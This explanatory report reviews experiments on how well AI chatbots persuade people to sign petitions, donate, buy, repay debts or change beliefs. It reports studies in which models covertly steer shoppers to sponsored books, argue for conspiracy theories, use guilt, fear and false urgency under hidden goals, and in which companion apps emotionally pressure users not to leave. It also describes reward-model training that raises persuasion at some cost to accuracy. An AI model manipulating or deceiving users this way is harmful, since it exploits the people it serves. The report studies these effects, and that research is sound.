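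One explanation is that attitudes changed mainly among the unconvinced, while signing rose mainly among prior supporters (defined as people with a rating above 5 on the seven-point scale before the chat). Facts can persuade doubters, but supporters may only need a prompt to act, which all eight strategies provided. Political scientists also distinguish persuading opponents from mobilising supporters. The explanation fits the results, but it rests on an exploratory analysis.

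### Giving to charity

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers, a more demanding comparison than a chat about recycling. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the most successful. They instructed Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants exchanged text messages for about ten minutes with a canvasser, with Claude or, in the control group, with an AI model on a neutral subject. Nobody told them whether the other party was human. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

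Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Claude's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the control group had only 341 people and the 95% confidence interval for the canvassers' effect was 1.5 to 11.6 points. The 14.7-point difference between Claude and the canvassers is more certain, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 points.

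Most of Claude's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts. Claude persuaded 6.0 percentage points more people to give anything, and its donors gave an average of 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus than the canvassers' donors did. A compliance rate that counted only the number of donors would make the gap look much smaller than a comparison of the amounts given.

The format favoured Claude because the canvassers had to type, couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start writing while they waited for a reply. In the same project's contests over political opinions, AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length. Canvassers might also do better face to face, where rapport may matter more. About four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

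Claude's 21.3 points are also far more than the 4.9 points of the bonus in the September petition experiment. The charities, models and bonus sizes differed, so the two figures are hard to compare. But one plausible reason for the gap is that Claude asked for the donation itself, while the petition chatbots asked for a signature. An experiment that measures only one act is therefore weak evidence of how well the same chatbot would do with another.

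### Buying things

Shoppers usually already want to buy something, so a chatbot can succeed just by changing what they choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who read eBooks to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they picked after the study. The software secretly assigned sponsored status to a random fifth of the books it displayed.

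| How people looked for a book | Share who chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to steer people to sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| The same without a label, with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% |

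When chatbots were instructed to persuade, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with about 20% expected from random choice. Labeling lowered the share to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The instructions to persuade added 34.4 percentage points, while switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant differences between them. The chatbots praised the sponsored books at length and gave the others short, flat descriptions or added caveats. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had played down the alternatives, although the researchers didn't vary this tactic at random.

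Readers give up very little by choosing one free book over another, so Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers take this as a sign of real conviction, because people steered by the chatbot kept their book as often as anyone else. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though the average price of a book in the catalogue was $7.40. The test shows that people valued steered and unsteered choices about equally, and valued neither very much. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1.2 points in the search group.

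*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments from 2023 and 2024 on a large international shopping platform. A chatbot that answered customers' questions before a purchase raised sales by 16.3% compared with no live help. Across the platform's uses of generative AI, the gains came mainly from more customers buying, while the value of each order stayed about the same. The experiments found no rise in returns or drop in ratings.

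Fang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't isolate persuasion. A customer who learns from a chatbot that a charger fits their phone may buy it without being persuaded to. Two of the five researchers were consultants to the platform and a third was an employee.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a language model trained further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Tannenbaum works for Javo's maker, which has an interest in the result. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors across 100 websites to Javo, a general-purpose AI model in the same chat window, or no AI agent. On 20 of the sites, visitors could also be assigned to human chat staff. In the intention-to-treat analysis, revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%).

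On the 20 sites with human staff, 11.26% of the people who chatted with Javo then bought, booked or made a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. Tannenbaum concludes that Javo was no worse than the staff, within a margin fixed in advance. But visitors chose whether to start a chat, and the human staff used a different chat window, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

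Akbulut and colleagues let participants stake a bonus of about £1 on an investment plan they had just discussed with a chatbot or read about on cards. More people invested after talking to the chatbot. In the health version, participants could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement, but the chatbot did no better than the cards. The researchers suggest that the model's built-in safeguards on health may have made it less engaging. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

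### Repaying a debt

AI systems did worst at getting people to hand over money they wanted to keep. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers at a Chinese online lender, using loans that fell due in 2021 and 2022. The late borrowers had missed payments of 1,128 yuan (about $160) on average. The AI callers had voices that were easy to recognise as synthetic. They sorted whatever the borrower said into one of seven categories and answered from a script. They were much less flexible than the chatbots in the petition experiments.

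Each month, the company randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by people who had fallen behind for a second time. For half of these debts, AI made the calls from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and human callers took over on day six. For the other half, human callers made all the calls. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue amount the company recovered, with a small deduction for late payment. On the first day of calls, AI recovered 9 percentage points less than human callers, a shortfall of a third. The gap grew to 12 points by day five. After human callers took over, it shrank to 2 points by day ten and 0.8 points by day 30, then hardly changed over the following year.

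The company also left nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less to AI callers permanently. Borrowers just below that limit should be much like borrowers just above it, so comparing the two groups shows what happens when human callers never take over. The AI callers were 9 points behind after a month and still 5 points behind after a year.

Human callers also tried harder than AI. In the randomised experiment, they made 29% more calls per borrower on the first day and more often rang the parents or colleagues whom borrowers had named as emergency contacts. From April 2022 the company stopped calling emergency contacts before day five, but AI still recovered 9.4 points less than human callers through day four.

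The clearest evidence on persuasion comes from the first call each borrower answered. About 44% of borrowers promised an AI caller that they would pay, roughly 21 percentage points less than the share who promised a human. Borrowers who made a promise to a human were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of that day than those who made one to an AI, even though the AI callers insisted on same-day payment while human callers also counted promises to pay the next day.

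Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. But borrowers chose whether to promise, so AI and human callers may have got promises from different kinds of borrower. Borrowers didn't hang up on AI callers more often in the first ten seconds, but their conversations with AI were about half a minute shorter, so the AI callers may have been bad at handling excuses and questions.

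Borrowers whom AI had called first were also more likely to miss later payments, by 2.3 percentage points for the next monthly payment and 1.3 points for the twelfth. When the first call came from a human at a weekend, or from an inexperienced human caller, any resulting loss disappeared within days. But even those calls worked much better than the AI calls, so a human caller as ineffective as the AI might have had the same lasting effect.

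AI callers sometimes do as well as people by phone. Choi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. Those callers did as well as proficient human staff, but their success rate fell by about 80% when they disclosed at the start that they were machines. The AI debt collectors in Choi and colleagues' study effectively disclosed this in every call through their synthetic voice, and they were asking for money instead of offering it. Disclosure doesn't always reduce success so much. Javo's chat window introduced it as an AI assistant, and it still sold about as well as human staff.

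### How costly were these acts?

None of these experiments had a current chatbot ask for a large sacrifice that people weren't already considering. Late borrowers had the most to lose, but they already owed the money. Online shoppers spent their own money, but they were already visiting a shop. Donors gave away part of a £1 bonus they had received for taking part, and petition signers gave a minute of their time and an email address.

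The September petition experiment varied the bonus from 50p to £4. When the bonus was £2 or £4, the chat raised donations by 12p, or around 4% of the money available, close to the 4.9% across all bonus sizes. This suggests that the effect persists when a few pounds are at stake, but it is almost no evidence about a request for £400.

Hackenburg and colleagues list vaccination, diet and news consumption as behaviours still to test. The researchers who ran the canvasser contest add votes for a candidate, large or regular donations, and compliance with public-health policy. Researchers could study most of these with ordinary field experiments, if they can get people to talk to a chatbot without paying them. Such experiments couldn't ethically test the most harmful acts, such as sending one's savings to a fraudster. Akbulut and colleagues invented all their charities, funds and supplements because,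 they point out, causing participants real harm would be indefensible.

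## Which wordings and tactics raise compliance?

All eight strategies in the March petition experiment made people more likely to sign, and their results were within 7.5 percentage points of one another, which is a typical spread. Psychologists have compared ways of asking since the 1960s, and techniques that looked very powerful in their first experiments usually proved weaker or less reliable in later ones.

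### Classic request techniques

The foot-in-the-door technique starts with a small request so that people are more likely to accept a larger one. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in their front yard. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Among people who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, 76% agreed. One explanation is that people who have said yes once start to see themselves as the kind of person who helps.

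The door-in-the-face technique begins with a request so large that almost everyone refuses. In 1975, Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to work as unpaid counsellors to young offenders for two hours a week over two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Half agreed, compared with 17% of students who heard only the zoo request. The usual explanation is that the person asking seems to have made a concession, so people feel they should make one too.

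Later experiments found smaller effects. Meta-analyses since 1984 have put the average correlation between either technique and compliance at roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A correlation of 0.15 means a gap of about 15 percentage points between the two groups if about half of people comply overall, and about 6.5 points if only 5% do.

Both techniques have limits. Genschow and colleagues found the same effect when they repeated the zoo experiment in 2021, but a 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that door-in-the-face mainly gets people to say yes, with no clear effect on whether they follow through. Foot-in-the-door backfired in a 1999 experiment by Chartrand and colleagues, where people complied less than the control group when the same person made the second request right after the first.

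Framing is how a single request is worded. A gain-framed message describes the benefits of acting, and a loss-framed message describes the harms of not acting. Much of the interest in framing comes from a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described a programme as certain to save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same average outcome. When they described the same programme as certain to let 400 people die, 22% preferred it. A large replication project in 2014 found the same effect at about half the original size.

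But Tversky and Kahneman's participants were choosing between a safe option and a risky one, and nobody was trying to persuade them. In persuasive messages, stressing gains rather than losses makes almost no difference on average. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analysed 165 comparisons with about 50,000 participants and found an average correlation of 0.016 between framing and persuasion. When half of people comply, that is a difference in compliance of less than two percentage points.

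### Small averages that change direction

O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including framing. They left out the foot-in-the-door and door-in-the-face tactics, which depend on an earlier request. The studies measured beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour, so only some of them are about compliance.

For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated the average advantage of one version over the other and a 95% prediction interval, the range where the result of a similar new study would probably fall. Someone planning a campaign can use this interval to judge how far to rely on the advantage, which a confidence interval for the average doesn't show.

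| Design choice | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gains instead of losses | 0.016 | −0.149 to 0.180 |
| A story instead of no story | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| A strong threat instead of a weak one | 0.100 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Adding "but you are free to refuse" | 0.175 | −0.008 to 0.346 |
| Adding "even a penny will help" | 0.222 | −0.013 to 0.434 |
| More evidence instead of less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
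| Confusing people briefly before giving a reason to agree | 0.287 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

The median of the 30 averages was about 0.10, and 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included zero. A strong threat, for example, works slightly better than a weak one on average, but in the next campaign it could easily work much better or much worse. In the last technique in the table, a seller might give a price in pennies, which briefly puzzles the customer, and then say that it's a bargain. This technique looks the most dependable, but the evidence comes from only 14 comparisons with 1,106 people.

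Averaging could hide conditions under which each technique works, so O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for them, checking for example whether it mattered that a message appeared in print or that the audience cared about the topic. Even in the most favourable conditions they could find, the correlation was typically only 0.06 or 0.07 higher than the overall average, and the results still varied in direction. They accept that subtler conditions, or combinations of three or more, might matter. They also can't tell from their data whether a message with several good features gains the sum of their advantages.

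Persuasive messages may still work. The correlations compare two versions of a message, and these can have similar effects because both persuade many people.

### Information, training and accuracy

The amount of evidence was one of only two choices that reliably worked in one direction, and language models can produce supporting claims almost without limit. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave chatbots one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or use deep canvassing, which relies on open questions and sympathetic listening. The most effective instruction, to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved people by 10.60 points on a 100-point agreement scale, compared with 8.34 for the basic one. Moral appeals and deep canvassing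 did worse than the basic instruction, at least as these models carried them out.

Conversations also worked better than written messages. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about three points more.

The researchers then tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first trained models to imitate successful conversations from an earlier experiment, and produced no clear gain. The second used a reward model, a separate AI model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for models with publicly available weights, but only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were more alike.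 The reward model made Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Larger models were also more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers believe the two versions are about the same size, so they attribute this to differences in the final stages of training. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

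Most of the successful changes also led the chatbot to make more checkable claims. Each extra claim was associated with an average of 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. An instruction to use facts might also make a chatbot sound more confident or stay closer to the topic, which could also persuade people.

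Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The reward model also lowered accuracy, by about two percentage points.

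Falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims rather than a cause of persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it was no more persuasive than when they gave it the ordinary information instruction. But telling it to invent information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying helps persuade people.

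Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average version they tested. With that combination, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average version.

### AI at human speed

Limiting how much information the AI can provide tests the role of information more directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. Their messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI models wrote 294 words in under a second, and changed attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

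Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see how well each of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims but became only 1.0 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. The AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

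When the researchers limited the AI to the coached debaters' typical message length and writing time, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. They also felt less understood, but that rating fell only about half as much.

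The experiment shows that the AI owed its lead to producing more text faster, but not whether length, speed or the number of claims mattered most, because the limits changed all three. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The researchers don't know why claims help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

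All of these results are about attitudes. In the petition experiments, giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes but the worst for collecting signatures. A chatbot that makes 37 claims may therefore not be the best choice for a campaign that needs people to act.

### Do true messages persuade better than false ones?

People in the debating experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied.

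*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) compared true and false messages more directly. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of these theories false. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o did about as well in both directions.

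These experiments had no control group, but in earlier studies with the same design, people who talked to the AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. A more serious limitation is that everyone started out unsure, so the results may not apply to firm believers or sceptics.

The truth had an advantage in some respects. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. A later experiment asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When chatbots argued for the theory, the largest rise for any model was 8.8 points, which could have been chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are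 more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The study measured only intentions to post.

When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support a theory, the model didn't, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. It still had some effect, because accurate facts can mislead when they are carefully selected and presented without context.

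Newer models varied widely when told to raise belief in conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for the truth, with AI models persuading people of true claims more easily than false ones in conversation. The advantage disappeared when the AI gave only a hint, with no discussion. The researchers suggest that people or models defending a false claim at length may contradict themselves in ways listeners can spot. The advantage was smaller for AI models than for human persuaders, who did worst when arguing for claims they knew were false.

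### Manipulative tactics

A persuader can also put pressure on people without saying anything false. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in separate experiments on public policy, money and health. People rated their view, then either exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or read the one-sided cards. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, and in half of them it also had instructions to use manipulative tactics.

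The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, turning people against an out-group, making them doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. Another AI model checked the replies for these tactics and found them in 30.3% of policy replies when the persuading model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

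The table shows the odds of each outcome after a conversation relative to the odds after reading the cards. In each cell, the first number is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Money | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
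| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked some of a bonus | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The effects on actions were smaller than the effects on beliefs, and many could be due to chance. Only the effects on agreeing to sign a petition and on staking a bonus in the money experiment were clear.

About 34% of people who read the policy cards agreed to sign a petition, compared with 39% of those who talked to the model with only a hidden goal and 40% of those who talked to the manipulative version. The manipulative version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the hidden-goal version, but agreement was only about one percentage point higher, a difference that chance could easily produce.

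The odds ratios also exaggerate how much better the chatbot did on money than on health. The manipulative version made 49% of people hold their view on an investment much more strongly, and 59% of people in the equivalent health group. The cards did this for 17% of people on investments and 58% on health, and that difference accounts for most of the gap between the odds ratios of 4.76 for investments and 1.04 for health.

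Manipulation can still help a model persuade people, as it did with some beliefs about money and health. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other people or institutions. The researchers didn't assign individual tactics at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting.

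Tactics are also difficult to count. The AI model that detected them was correct on about 95% of clear examples, but agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of harder cases.

### Labels and arguing back

Some proposed rules would require labels on AI-generated messages. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to the size of that shift.

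Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people who saw arguments with an AI label judged them less persuasive than people who saw the same arguments with a human label. In another study, people thought less of the source of advice when they knew it was AI, but were just as willing to use or share the advice. One possible explanation for both findings is that a label changes what people think of a message more than it changes the message's effect on them.

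People may resist AI less than they resist other people. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments, run with Jung, in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it's better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but an AI model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed, and Tomaino concludes that they saw little point in arguing with it. The topics were low-stakes, and people may argue harder about politics or money.

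The researchers who ran the debating experiments suggest that, even without such beliefs, the AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of objections. They point out that people usually hold less firmly to views they adopted without much thought, yet the AI's effects didn't fade any faster than those of the human persuaders as a whole.

AI labels seem to matter more when people are free to leave. In the loan-renewal calls described earlier, success fell by about 80% when the AI callers said at the start that they were machines. Someone who gets a sales call can hang up, while a paid study participant has a reason to keep reading. People may also mind an AI that is selling something more than one that is discussing college sports.

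Labeling a chatbot as an AI also doesn't tell people whether it is biased. People who talked to Costello and colleagues' chatbots rated the misleading ones, which argued for a conspiracy theory, about as unbiased as the ones that argued against it. Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them, or that someone has paid for a recommendation, gives them information that an AI label doesn't.

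### When users say goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, a language model played the user, chatted briefly, and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, focuses on well-being and never did this.

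The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye message, and received one of six replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye (control) | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| "I exist solely for you", with a plea to stay | 0.9 | 42 seconds |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
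| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 seconds |

De Freitas and colleagues describe the best result as an increase of up to 14 times, but the ratio is so large because people in the control group hardly wrote anything. The absolute difference was about three messages and 80 seconds.

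The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, so many of these replies weren't compliance with a request to stay. People often answered out of politeness, and some were annoyed. But in the "One more thing" group, everyone who kept writing showed curiosity about what the companion had to say.

The tactics can also hurt the companies. In a further experiment, they made people more likely to say they would stop using the app and criticise it to others. The needy and controlling messages had the strongest effect.

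### Does wording matter less than attention?

The most effective goodbye also gave people a reason to keep paying attention. Most experiments on AI persuasion pay participants for their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that its political conversations with AI typically lasted 14 minutes, and acknowledges that these conditions would be hard to reproduce without paying people. It also notes that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. If so, a campaign may gain more from reaching more people than from improving its arguments.

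In the earlier charity example, the email added 5 percentage points among the 40% of people who opened it, or 2 points across everyone it was sent to. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that instructing the AI to use facts made it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction did. If better arguments improved the charity's email by the same proportion, its overall effect would rise to about 2.5 points. The charity could get the same result by keeping the old text and raising the share of people who open the email from 40% to 51%. Raising that share to 60% would increase the effect to 3 points. This assumes that the additional readers respond like the existing ones, but they may be less interested.

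Wording matters more when people have already decided to do something and only need to choose how. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The shoppers were already paying attention and wanted a book, so the chatbot only had to influence which one they picked.

Wording can also get people to open a message. They decide whether to open an email largely from the sender's name and the subject line, so an experiment that pays everyone to read the message can't measure how well a subject line works. To measure that, the charity would have to randomise the subject line as well as the text, then count signatures among everyone it emailed.

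## Who complies more, and who less?

A campaign can choose its audience or write differently to different people. Choosing an audience helps if the same message affects some people more than others (general persuadability). Tailoring the message helps if different people respond best to different messages (matching). Either can be true without the other. If a chatbot affects young people twice as much as old people whatever it says, tailoring its arguments to age gains nothing. If liberals respond best to an argument about fairness, and conservatives respond just as strongly to one about loyalty, neither group is more persuadable, but tailoring the argument to each group still helps.

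### Testing for persuadability and matching

To find out whether its email persuades older or younger people more, the charity has to compare the email's effect in each group, because signing rates alone can mislead. Suppose 10% of people over 50 sign after getting the email, and 8% would have signed anyway. Among younger people, 6% sign and 2% would have signed anyway. Older people sign more often, but the email raises their signing rate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 4 for younger people. Statisticians call this difference in effects an interaction between the email and age.

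To test matching, the charity could write one email about fairness and another about loyalty, and send each to a random half of the liberals and a random half of the conservatives. If matching works, the fairness email should do better among liberals and the loyalty email among conservatives. If the fairness email does better with both groups, the charity should send it to everyone. A mismatched email may do worse than an ordinary one, so to learn whether tailoring is worth the trouble, the charity should compare tailored emails with its best single email for everybody.

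Both tests need far more people than a test of the average effect. The table uses the formula from earlier, with 80% power and a control group in which 4% of people sign.

| What the charity wants to detect | Expected result | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| An average effect | 2 pp | 3,720 |
| A large difference between two equal age groups | 3 pp in one, 1 pp in the other | 14,850 |
| A smaller difference between them | 2.5 pp in one, 1.5 pp in the other | 59,400 |
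| An advantage of tailored emails over a generic one | 2.5 pp against 2 pp | 73,500 |

Each age group contains only half the people, so the estimate of its effect is less precise, and the difference between the groups combines the uncertainty of both. That difference has a standard error twice as large as the average effect's, so detecting a difference as big as the average effect takes four times as many people, and detecting a difference half as big takes 16 times as many. Testing tailoring also takes many people, because its advantage over a decent generic email is usually small.

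Researchers also tend to test many traits at once. If they test 14 unrelated traits at the usual 5% level, and none of them matters, they have a 51% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they run more tests.

### People who start out opposed

The clearest pattern in AI studies is that people who disagree at the start change their ratings most. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the most persuasive combination in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26 points, compared with 16 on average. In the contest between AI systems and human persuaders, 48% of the people who opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the type of human persuader.

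The rating scale could produce much of this pattern. If a chatbot moves everyone a fifth of the way from their current rating to 100, someone who starts at 20 gains 16 points and someone who starts at 80 gains 4. The choice of measure also matters for actions, since two groups with different signing rates can have the same odds ratio but different effects in percentage points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of a ceiling most clearly. In its American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. They rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and more than half started at or very near 100. Among Trump supporters who started below 100, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up rating their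 likelihood of voting 4.0 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those who started at 100, the difference was 0.8 points. For Harris supporters, the equivalent advantage of the pro-Harris chatbot was 5.2 points among those who started below 100 and 0.5 points among those who started at 100.

People at the end of a scale can also seem to react against a message even when it hasn't put them off. In the Canadian experiment, supporters of Mark Carney who had rated their likelihood of voting at 100 gave ratings 1.2 points lower after talking to a pro-Carney chatbot. This may be because ratings vary a little from one moment to the next, and from 100 they can only go down. Lin and colleagues explain a similar drop in Poland as regression to the mean.

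Lin and colleagues also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, in which a chatbot argued against the views of people who already felt strongly. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards voting yes, relative to a control group, while strong supporters moved only 5.6 points towards voting no. Both groups had nearly the whole scale to move along, so lack of room can't explain the difference. But with just 99 strong opponents and 209 strong supporters, the difference is on the borderline of what chance could produce. The case for legalisation may also have been stronger, or less familiar, than the case against.

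Signing in the petition experiments rose mainly among supporters, so opponents aren't the best people to ask for a signature, even if their attitudes change a lot. Similarly, in the American election results, the chatbots changed candidate preferences mostly among people who supported the other candidate, and raised the likelihood of voting mostly among people who already supported the chatbot's candidate. When Lin and colleagues asked how people would vote if the election were held that day, the effect was about the same for both groups, perhaps because these two changes balanced out.

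### Knowledge, trust and personality

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the broadest test of who is affected. The researchers divided people into 49 overlapping groups based on 14 demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI systems had a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of these groups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The other four groups aren't necessarily exceptions, because a small group can easily miss statistical significance even if the AI's lead is as large there as elsewhere.

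After correction for the number of tests, only two of the 14 traits changed the size of the AI systems' lead: initial agreement with the policy and knowledge of the issue. A ceiling effect may partly explain the result for initial agreement. The AI systems led by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This would make sense if AI persuades by supplying more facts than a person can, because facts persuade people less when they have already heard them.

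These results measure the AI's lead over human persuaders, which could be constant even if some people are much easier to persuade than others. If young people moved ten points further than old people with both AI and human persuaders, the AI's lead would be the same in both age groups. The results suggest that no large group is more persuaded by humans than by AI, but they are weaker evidence that everyone is equally easy to persuade.

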